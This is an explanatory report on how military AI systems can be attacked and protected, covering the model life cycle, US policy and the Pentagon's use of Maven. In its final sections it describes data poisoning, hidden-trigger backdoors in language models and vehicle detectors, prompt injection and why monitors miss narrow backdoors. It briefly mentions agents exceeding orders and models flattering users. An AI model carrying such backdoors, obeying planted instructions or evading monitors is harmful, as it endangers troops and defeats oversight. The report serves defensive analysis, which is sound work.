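# Protecting military AI systems from foreign interference

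## What a military AI system consists of and where a rival can reach it

A military AI system is a trained model together with the data, software, chips, networks and people through which an armed force uses it. Armed forces use such systems to recognise objects in images, sort intelligence, plan operations and steer uncrewed weapons. Foreign interference is a deliberate act by or for another state to steal, alter, deceive, degrade or switch off such a system. The definition of the system covers more than the model because a rival may never need to touch the model. It may be easier to reach the firm that labels the photographs, or to change the scene in front of the camera.

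### Three kinds of system

Militaries use image recognition in sensors and weapons. Ukrainian crews, for example, fit attack drones with Skynode S, a small onboard computer from the company Auterion that can keep tracking a target on camera after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. A model like this does one narrow task on a modest chip, far from any data centre.

A decision-support system sorts information for commanders or recommends actions to them, but commanders keep the formal decision. The best-known example is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 as a project to identify objects in drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map and helps staff choose targets. The system uses image recognition, so a recognition error can reach a commander's screen.

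General-purpose language models do office work as well as military work. The Pentagon offers several through GenAI.mil, a platform it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. At the end of August 2026 it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. By then more than 1.7 million people had used the platform, out of a workforce of over 3 million. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the expansion as a push of AI deeper into everyday military work. The two new assistants are cleared for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and the Pentagon intends its version of ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Unlike a detector, a language model reads whatever documents its users give it, and some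 of those documents come from strangers.

### One detector, from the first photograph to the latest update

Consider a drone's vehicle detector. It takes a camera frame and returns boxes with labels such as "tank" or "truck". In symbols it is a function f(x; w), where x is the frame and w stands for the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever holds the file of weights can run, study and alter the model. To train it, engineers collect n frames with correct labels y, and an algorithm searches for the weights that make the average error smallest:

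minimise over w: (1/n) × [L(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

L is the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the label. The model learns what a tank looks like from the examples, without anyone writing a rule for it. The formula also shows where a rival can reach the system. The rival can change the examples, the weights w, the frame the camera captures on a mission, or the code and chips that do the computing. The rival can also copy w without changing how the system runs.

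Two American studies follow this life cycle closely. A committee of outside experts wrote the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) for the US Air Force, and Smith and Ingram, two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025).

Building the detector starts with photographs, which drone crews and satellite operators supply and contractors mark with boxes and labels. Labelled images are expensive, so engineers often fill gaps with public or commercial datasets. A rival can attempt data poisoning at this stage by planting corrupted examples in the data from which the model learns. It might alter images in a public collection or recruit someone at the labelling firm. It might not need to hack anything, since camouflage and decoys can distort training data at the source,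 as the National Academies committee pointed out. A rival that can only read the dataset still benefits, because it can infer from the gaps what the detector will probably fail to recognise.

During training, many more parties can affect the detector: the contractor's engineers, the company that hosts their computers, the makers of the chips, and the volunteers who maintain free software libraries. Most teams download a model that someone else has trained and continue training it on their own images. Whoever supplied that model could have left a backdoor in it, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Smith and Ingram reproduce a 2017 demonstration in which a road-sign model mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a small yellow square on it.

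Criminals or pranksters, if not states, already use the software route. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a leading toolkit for training models. Installation tools downloaded the malicious package instead of the real one, and it collected usernames and files from victims' machines and sent them out. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that could run hostile code when a user loaded them, and models exploiting the same weakness were still appearing a year later. Smith and Ingram attribute none of this to a foreign government and report no harm to a weapon, but a defence contractor may well use the same toolkits. This is supply-chain risk in the ordinary sense, the danger that an adversary sabotages or subverts a system through a supplier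 or component. US law also treats supply-chain risk as a ground for excluding a supplier.

Testing and evaluation checks, before and after fielding, that a system works as specified, including under attack. Before delivery, testers run the detector on images that the engineers held back from training. A rival who altered those images could keep some battlefield situations out of the test.

The finished model is usually too large for a drone, so an integrator shrinks it. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little. Smith and Ingram cite several experiments in which the compression itself triggered harmful behaviour. The full-size model could then pass every test while the compressed copy misbehaved, which is a good reason to test the copy that will be deployed.

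In the field, operators and mechanics handle the drone, and the enemy is within view of its sensors. An evasion attack makes a finished model give a wrong output by altering its input, without changing the model. Paint, netting or a decoy may be enough. The enemy may also get hold of the drone. In the Hermes attack, researchers with physical access to a graphics processor recovered a whole model by reading the unencrypted traffic between the processor and the rest of the computer. Not every drone has that type of hardware, but a crash behind enemy lines still gives the enemy a chip with the weights on it.

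Such a capture gives the rival knowledge of the model's weights and design, which changes its access from black-box to white-box. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a stricter definition. It counts an attacker as white-box only if he also knows the training data, and calls everything between black-box and white-box gray-box.

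As the seasons change and new vehicles appear, engineers retrain the detector on footage from recent missions. That footage includes the enemy, who could parade decoys for a month to push the next version in a direction that suits him. The National Academies committee noted, without resolving the trade-off, that separating training data from operational networks blocks several attacks but also slows the updates that keep a detector useful. The update channel is also a target, because a rival who slipped a malicious file into it could reach every drone that installs the new version.

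### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers try to protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the model, its data and its secrets. Integrity means nobody has altered the model, the data or the outputs without permission, so the system still does what its owners intended. Availability means the system responds when its users need it. *Hacking AI*, a primer by Andrew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies these three categories to military machine learning, and the main attacks fit them reasonably well.

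| Attack | What the rival does | When | Property broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Copies weights or data, or reconstructs them from the model's answers | Any stage | Confidentiality |
| Data poisoning | Plants corrupted examples | Collection, training, updating | Integrity; availability if the model becomes useless |
| Backdoor | Builds in behaviour that waits for a trigger | Before fielding or in an update; the trigger comes in use | Integrity |
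| Evasion | Changes what the model sees | In use | Integrity |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in text that a language model reads | In use | Any of the three |
| Denial of service | Overloads, slows or cuts off the system | Mostly in use | Availability |

A rival can steal much of a model's value without breaking in, by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers to copy its abilities. This is called distillation. Jamming is a crude form of denial of service. A subtler form is the energy-latency attack, in which the attacker submits inputs chosen to make the model use unusual amounts of time or power. Vassilev and colleagues note that this attack requires only black-box access.

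Prompt injection fits the scheme worst. The term covers instructions hidden in material that a language model reads, which the model then follows. *Thinking about security AI systems*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses it more widely, for any user input designed to make a model behave in an unintended way. Hidden instructions are more worrying for an armed force because the attacker needs no account on the system. If an analyst asks an assistant to summarise fifty foreign documents and one contains a planted sentence, the summary could be false, the assistant could stall, or files could leak, depending on the sentence and the assistant's permissions. Smith and Ingram mention a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, that could have leaked data through the documents it consulted.

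The NIST taxonomy first divides AI systems into predictive, such as the vehicle detector, and generative, such as a chatbot. Within each type, it sorts attacks by whether the attacker aims to break availability, integrity or privacy (its word for confidentiality). For generative systems it adds misuse, which means getting around the developer's restrictions. It also classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, how much the attacker knows, and what the attacker controls, which may be training data, labels, the model, source code, the inputs in use, or only the ability to submit queries.

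According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the system sees in use, although control of the source code offers another way in. This double requirement is a serious obstacle for a criminal who wants to fool a bank, but a wartime enemy already controls how its own vehicles look to the system and so needs only to reach the training data.

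The British framework classifies attacks by method. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* lists seven classes. An attacker can study a model to learn its properties (characterisation), work back from it to its training data (inversion), poison that data, or corrupt the training itself. An attacker can also tamper with the inputs, the model's stored files (which the NCSC calls artifacts), or the hardware. The NCSC links each class to one or more of eight goals, including reconnaissance, wasted resources, hidden behaviours and wider access to the system. Evasion and prompt injection both seem to belong under input manipulation, and the rigged compression step under artifact manipulation. Hardware has its own class, which suits equipment that an enemy can capture, though the NCSC says research on hardware attacks is underdeveloped.

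Neither scheme is final, though the disagreement is more about how to classify attacks than about what attackers can do. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, object that NIST's categories overlap, so that model poisoning, for example, has three identification numbers. They sort attacks by technique instead and list eleven, including two that they could not find in NIST's list.

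Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computers to traditional cybersecurity, but a foreign intelligence service can attack those computers too. According to both American life-cycle studies, it is likely to get in through ordinary weaknesses in software and networks. The National Academies committee judged that these weaknesses may be a larger risk than the novel attacks, and that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against a well-protected Air Force system. But it cautioned that an attack developed on an accessible model often works on a similar one that the attacker has never seen. The committee was also writing in 2023, before the Pentagon gave its whole workforce chatbots that read outside text.

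### Why a model is not like other software

In ordinary software, a saboteur has to change the code, and a careful reviewer can find the change. The detector's behaviour can change completely while its code stays the same, because the behaviour comes from the weights and the weights come from the training data. Comparing files will show whether someone swapped the weights after delivery, but not whether someone poisoned the training photographs from the start.

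Reading the weights does not help much either. NCSC staff, quoted by Tech Monitor, wrote that with a model it is "often challenging (or even impossible) to fully understand why it's doing what it's doing". Testing is also limited because nobody can check a model under every input, a weakness the agency also named, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for security in machine learning*. The National Academies committee called testing every possible backdoor trigger intractable, and recommended monitors that watch the model in operation and step in when its performance drops. Such a monitor may catch a detector that gets worse overall, but a detector that misses a single type of vehicle on a single day would be much harder to notice.

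Repairing a trained model also differs from repairing ordinary software. A programmer who finds a bug rewrites the faulty line and sends out a patch. A detector that mistakes vans with roof racks for missile launchers has no faulty line to rewrite, because the error is spread across a great many weights. Engineers can retrain it with corrected examples, but retraining may disrupt something that used to work, and the NCSC advises reassessing security with each new version. If poisoning caused the error, engineers also have to find the bad examples or discard the dataset.

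One common remedy, adversarial training, feeds the model examples of known attacks with the right answers attached. The National Academies committee found that ordinary performance often seems to fall as resistance to attack rises, and that such defences do not hold against novel attacks. Engineers adopt defences because they appear to work. Cryptographers can often prove that a cipher is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that no comparable proof exists for the machine-learning methods in wide use.

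### What counts as foreign interference

A detector that suddenly misses tanks may be under attack, or it may have dirt on its lens or have been trained without images of snow. The National Academies committee lists both kinds of cause, along with updates to sensor software, which can change the image just enough to cause a model to make errors. The committee groups accidents and attacks together as "AI corruption", which is sensible for testers, who need to know whether the system works. A government deciding how to respond has to distinguish them, because only a deliberate act by or for another state is foreign interference.

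Interference also excludes a model's own misbehaviour. A chatbot may invent a supply route, or an agent (a model that can act through software tools) may exceed its orders, with no outsider involved. The same conduct would be interference if a rival had planted the instruction. A rival that uses its own AI to steer drones or write propaganda is not interfering either, but one that uses it to break into Maven is, because it targets a military AI system. People inside the force interfere only if they act for a rival. A clerk who tricks GenAI.mil into ignoring a restriction for his own convenience is a disciplinary problem, but if he does it for a foreign service, he is an agent of interference.

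These distinctions are hard to apply in practice because the first evidence is usually just a wrong answer on a screen. Attribution means establishing who caused an incident with enough confidence to act on it, but here investigators must first establish whether anyone caused it at all. Mistaking an accident for an attack, or an attack for an accident, could be dangerous in a crisis between nuclear powers. Either mistake could undermine strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed rival has a strong incentive to strike first or escalate.

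## Why governments treat this as a national security priority

Governments give the protection of military AI systems high priority mainly because armed forces are coming to depend on them, most visibly in the United States. A flaw matters more when a force cannot easily manage without the system. Governments have three other reasons: a rival can copy a model, a corrupted model may seem to work normally until a war begins, and doubt about a force's own systems may weaken deterrence even if nobody attacks them. The evidence for dependence is much stronger than the evidence for the other three.

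### Dependence

In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that 1.5 million of its people used AI each month, up from about 80,000 six months earlier. He expected three quarters of the department to be using it by the end of the year, Military Times reported. A few weeks before, he had said the same rise took a year, according to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026). Six months fits the history of GenAI.mil better, since the platform had passed one million "unique users" by 9 February, two months after it opened, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. A unique user may have tried the chatbot only once, but many evidently returned. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that an official claimed that weekly figure in September.

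These counts measure how widely the Pentagon uses AI, but not how heavily it depends on AI. Users praise GenAI.mil for help with memos, slides and award paperwork, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Losing that help may delay a user's work by only an afternoon.

Maven is better evidence. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). According to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), Maven has also replaced between six and ten separate systems and now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. One system is probably easier to protect than several, but a single failure can now affect much more of the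 department's work.

The Pentagon has also brought commercial models onto its classified networks. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and the start-up Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the largest test so far. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That rate is plausible, since the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research centre, estimated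 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. But the number of strikes does not show how many depended on Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) could only assume that it played a central role.

With Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. If Maven stopped, those 20 people could not do the work of 2,000 by hand. The potential loss grows as a force adopts such a system, because the force achieves more with it and becomes less able to work without it as it reassigns staff and lets old skills lapse.

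A dispute with a supplier showed how hard it was for the Pentagon to replace one part of a military AI system. Maven used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which refused to let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Hours before the bombing began, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon kept using Claude during the war because it relied on the model too heavily to stop, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American newspaper investigations. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude, the government might have used its legal powers to keep it, according to India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran*, which relays The Washington Post. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that the Pentagon could not quickly replace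 Claude, even though no enemy had interfered with it.

Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the larger problem is American security agencies' dependence on AI infrastructure they do not own. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, adds that the government cannot replicate the technology or easily stop using it.

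Maven's main contribution is speed, however, and speed had not won the Iran war: Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. An enemy who disabled Maven would have slowed the American campaign considerably but might not have changed its outcome. Speed could matter more against an opponent of equal strength, but the Iran war is not enough evidence to tell.

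### Copying

A rival that copies a file of model weights gets everything the training produced without paying for the research, and can then make as many copies as it likes. The theft is also harder to notice than the theft of a tank, because the original stays where it was. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, said in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) that adversaries were working to steal American AI as fast as the Pentagon was expanding its partnerships with the companies that make it. His bill with the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand would require large AI contractors to report stolen weights to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering the theft.

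The argument is sound for a model but weaker for a whole military AI system. Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, according to Palantir's public demonstrations, and needs secure computers and people who know how to use it, none of which a thief gets by stealing the weights. A stolen general-purpose model also becomes outdated quickly, since its makers keep releasing better ones.

Part of the supposed military advantage from AI is commercially available. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. If the public sometimes has better models than the armed forces, a foreign intelligence service can get much of what it wants by subscribing to commercial models.

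Theft is probably most damaging for specialised military models, such as a vehicle detector trained on secret images. A rival with the weights can look for camouflage that fools the detector, and what it finds stays useful for as long as the military uses that version. The rival could benefit from the theft even if it never builds a comparable system.

### Silent failure

Manipulation of a military AI model can be harder to notice than jamming, which a pilot notices when the radio link cuts out. If a model has learned to overlook one type of launcher, a staff officer may not notice because it still handles everything else correctly. A former CIA official warned in The Cipher Brief that ordinary security monitoring would rarely catch such manipulation.

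The danger is greatest in a decision-support system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a backdoor that makes the system target allied forces. Some research suggests that a backdoor can survive standard safety measures, including testers' attempts to break the model. Commanders would still approve each strike, but they would choose from a list of targets that the model had distorted.

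Researchers have observed these failures in experiments. Proponents of this argument tend to leave out that the attacker has difficulties too. It cannot check that its backdoor survived the latest retraining unless it has access to the fielded system, and it may have to wait years for a chance to use it. A government planning a war around such a backdoor would itself be taking a considerable risk.

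Silent failure deserves more attention than an outage of the same size. During an outage, staff know they must fall back on other methods. If they trust a corrupted system, they have no reason to do so, and the result can be far worse than the fallback methods would have produced.

### Credibility

Deterrence depends on what a rival believes about a country's weapons and its leaders' willingness to use them. If the leaders suspect that someone has tampered with their targeting system, they may hesitate, and a rival that expects this has less to fear. The rival might achieve the same effect without tampering, by leaking a claim that it had planted a backdoor. The Pentagon would struggle to disprove the claim because testers cannot try every possible trigger.

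The source usually cited for this concern is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress created in 2018. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the commission says that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. That claim is about adoption, and weaker deterrence is an inference from it. The inference is hard to test because a rival that attacks rarely explains whether it would have held back from a more confident opponent.

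Doubts about AI do not seem to have stopped American forces from using it. Maven's user base doubled in a year that included a public quarrel over one of its models and a disastrous strike on a school. Too much trust may be the more common problem. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, and The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* urges analysts to learn when to question AI recommendations. A force's confidence in a system needs to match how well the system works, which is harder to achieve than high confidence. Governments also add to the doubts whenever they publicise military AI's vulnerability to win funding for protecting it.

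### How the priority entered American policy

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence approved its final report on 1 March 2021 and, as Inside Defense noted, presented most of its findings in terms of competition with China. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its vice-chairman was Robert Work, who had started Maven as deputy secretary of defense. The commission's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* calls AI systems "a new target for attack" and says that protecting them is, with rare exceptions, an afterthought. It cites a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The commission asked for a national framework for AI assurance and for dedicated red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses.

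Attacks on AI were only one of the five threats in that chapter. The other four concerned what adversaries might do with AI or data, such as spreading propaganda or engineering pathogens. Dakota Digital Academy's *AI Security* credits the final report with more than 19 provisions of the defence act for fiscal 2021, but that act became law two months before the commission approved the report, so the provisions presumably came from the commission's earlier recommendations.

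President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024. It directed agencies to use AI for national security and treated foreign intelligence threats to the American AI industry as a matter for the intelligence services. Under Biden, companies could volunteer their most advanced models for testing by NIST, a civilian body, while the government pressed for shared international norms.

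The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put more weight on rapid adoption. It also called for protecting national security systems from malicious inputs and for a centre where companies and government could share information about threats to AI. That year the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

In June 2026 President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with NSPM-11, which orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect it from interference by adversaries and suppliers. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) presents it as an attempt to do both. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's memorandum than change, while Nguyen points out that testing has moved in-house and become a condition of contracts. The two administrations seem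 to agree at least on the need for protection. They differ more over who should test the models and how much delay the testing is worth.

### Whether delay is the larger danger

Many defence officials see slow adoption as the greater threat. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned about attacks on AI, also wrote in its *Final Report Executive Summary* that the United States "must act now to field AI systems". It thought the country could lose its military technical superiority to China within a decade, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The White House complains in NSPM-11 that earlier administrations' bureaucracy slowed adoption while competitors kept deploying. When people called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief answered that "unilateral disarmament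 is the wrong approach".

The slogan has a good argument behind it. A force that waits a year for a useful system loses A − F for that year, the same amount it would lose if a saboteur had switched the system off. The loss from waiting is certain, while sabotage might never happen.

But that comparison covers only a system that stops, and a corrupted system that staff still trust can do worse than stop. Suppose there is a chance p that a rival has corrupted the system unnoticed. Fielding it is then worth (1 − p)A + pC on average, and this beats the fallback when

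p < (A − F) / (A − C).

In an invented example, A is 100 and F is 40. If staff notice corruption at once and fall back, C is also 40 and the limit is 100 per cent, so the force should field the system however likely an attack is. If the corrupted system directs fire at friendly troops and C is −500, the limit drops to 60/600, or 10 per cent. The case against delay is therefore strong where failures are obvious and mild, and much weaker for targeting. Even an office chatbot may not be a mild case, because it can leak what its users type, a danger that some GenAI.mil users have raised.

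If dependence reduces F to 10 while C stays at −500, the limit rises to 15 per cent. A force that has lost its fallback has reason to keep using a system it trusts less, which is roughly what the Pentagon did with Claude. Continuing to practise the old methods therefore helps protect the force, and it need not delay the new system.

A security check also has to reduce p enough to justify the time it takes. A two-week check that greatly reduces p easily meets that standard. Officials who complain about bureaucracy may well be thinking of two-year approval processes that mostly produce paperwork, which are hard to justify.

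### Incumbents and secrecy

Some critics worry more about who benefits from the threat than about whether it is real. Security requirements favour large companies, which can afford staff with security clearances and protected data centres. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), the decision locks in Palantir's technology across the armed forces. The 2021 commission itself warned that consolidation in the AI industry threatened American competitiveness.

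Secrecy can also hide decisions that have little to do with foreign spies. According to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about its contractual safeguards or how it used the tools. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over permitted uses, which gives critics another reason to ask what "security" covers.

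The Pentagon can reply that it cleared eight companies for its classified networks to avoid depending on one. This answers part of the objection, but most of the eight are very large companies, and each new supplier gives foreign intelligence services another target. The Pentagon also wants government-owned data centres, partly because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial ones.

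The critics have the better case on secrecy. An armed force has good reason to hide a detector's weaknesses from its enemies, but publishing the terms on which a company lets the military use its model would rarely help an attacker. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would give the Pentagon more information, but not necessarily the public.

### Ordinary errors and sabotage

The most serious objection is that military AI does more harm through ordinary mistakes than through anything a rival has done to it. During the Iran war, an American missile probably struck a primary school in Minab, killing more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. Money.bg, relaying sources familiar with a preliminary Pentagon inquiry, reported that the military had used outdated coordinates. The building had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over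 Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quoted a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The reported cause involves no sabotage, though it does not establish what part Maven played.

Maven's earlier record is not very reassuring either. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider deliberate attacks alongside many failures that can happen without an enemy, including models learning the wrong goal or producing output that flatters users or encourages escalation.

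The public record supports the objection so far, but successful sabotage may look like an ordinary mistake, and a government that discovers it has reasons to keep quiet. The wars in question were also against Iran and Somali militants, so they provide little evidence of what a stronger intelligence service could do.

Accidents and sabotage also differ in timing. Accidental errors occur throughout a system's life, so its owners have some chance to notice and correct them. But an attacker can save a hidden flaw for the first day of a war and use it against every copy of the model at once. A system with a low average error rate can therefore still fail catastrophically when war begins.

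Even so, the two problems compete for money less than the objection implies. Outdated and planted coordinates both enter a targeting system as data that nobody has checked recently. A force that records where each entry came from and rechecks the entry before a strike has a chance of catching either.

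## Tampering through training data and hidden triggers

A rival can plant a hidden flaw in a model's training data years before a war. In published experiments, this has worked well against language models but poorly against a military vehicle detector. Nobody yet has a reliable way to find such a flaw in a large model, or to be certain of removing it.

### How poisoned examples change a model

The algorithm that minimises the average training error treats every example as honest. Suppose a rival slips m altered photographs in among n honest ones. The engineers then unknowingly minimise the sum of two errors:

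[L(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)] + [L(f(x̃₁; w), ỹ₁) + … + L(f(x̃ₘ; w), ỹₘ)]

The left bracket is the error on the unaltered photographs. In the right bracket, x̃ is an altered photograph and ỹ is the label the rival chose for it.

If the altered photographs look just like the unaltered ones but carry wrong labels, no set of weights can fit both. Training produces a compromise, and the detector gets worse at recognising vehicles in general. Testers have a good chance of noticing this degradation because the detector's score on their own photographs drops.

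A backdoor removes the conflict by putting the same mark, the trigger, in all the rival's altered photographs. Honest photographs lack the mark, so the model can fit both sets by giving the right label when the mark is absent and the rival's label when it is present. The test score hardly changes, because the testers' photographs do not contain the mark either. Researchers therefore measure both the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and clean performance, which is the ordinary test score.

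In a clean-label attack, a rival makes small changes to correctly labelled training images, so a reviewer who checks only the labels will not notice the tampering.

Military developers often rely on outside data. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this. The lead researchers, who work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, use the example of a model that monitors network traffic for intruders. An attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site or put up a fake copy of a well-known one. The trigger may also arrive in the force's own sensor data. If someone labels an intruder's traffic as harmless while cleaning that data, the next version of the model learns to let it through.

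### How many documents an attacker needs

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

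The team, which included staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set in which a trigger phrase was followed by random words. These documents were meant to make the finished model write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

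The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion. The poisoned share was therefore

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent.

At 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have needed 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length. A single person could write and post 250 documents, though the documents would still have to get past the developer's filters and into the training set.

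The main limitation is that the trigger produced only gibberish. A staff officer whose assistant starts printing nonsense will notice and stop using it, so this backdoor is closer to an outage than to a corrupted target list. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues also taught models to switch from English to German, or to comply with harmful requests, when a trigger appeared. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. In the experiments on harmful requests, they poisoned only the fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A defence contractor that adapts a model to its own documents should not expect their volume to neutralise a few poisoned ones.

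In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. That goes further than the experiment, which tested models only up to 13 billion parameters. The experiment also provides little evidence about more complicated behaviour, which may take more examples to teach.

### Poisoned detectors of military vehicles

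The evidence on image recognition is thinner and more reassuring. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on vehicle detectors at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Because no suitable military dataset was available, they collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They blended a small coloured patch into some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". A successful attack would make the detector report a military truck whenever the patch appeared in an image.

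They tried this on two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, varying the patch size and the share of poisoned images. Without poisoning, the two detectors scored 94 and 95 out of 100 on F1, a measure that is lowered by both missed objects and false alarms.

| Share of training images poisoned | Best attack success rate | F1 on clean images in that run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (YOLOv10 only) | 10.0% | 87.9 |
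| 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |

A rival that can alter two fifths of a military dataset already has very deep access, and even then the attack worked only about half the time. It also ruined the detector's ordinary performance, so any competent tester would have become suspicious. The researchers also noticed that the detectors often called vehicles trucks about as frequently in clean images as in images with the patch. The models seem to have learned mainly from the wrong labels and little from the patch. Under the distinction drawn above, this was closer to degradation than to a backdoor.

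Vehicle detectors may still be vulnerable. The team tested one type of attack on a small dataset of images taken mostly from the ground, and added the patches digitally. The same attack had reached success rates of 48.5 and 75.7 per cent on two larger civilian datasets, with 30 per cent of the images poisoned. Liezenga and colleagues also warn that stealthier attacks already work against simpler image classifiers, and that someone may adapt them to detectors. Determining whether detectors are safe would require larger and more realistic military datasets, which armed forces have good reasons not to publish.

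### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After its initial training, a language model goes through several more rounds of training before anyone uses it. If those rounds erased backdoors, poisoned web text would matter much less. Souly and colleagues found some evidence that further training can help, since the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. But they did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive the full process of turning a model into an assistant.

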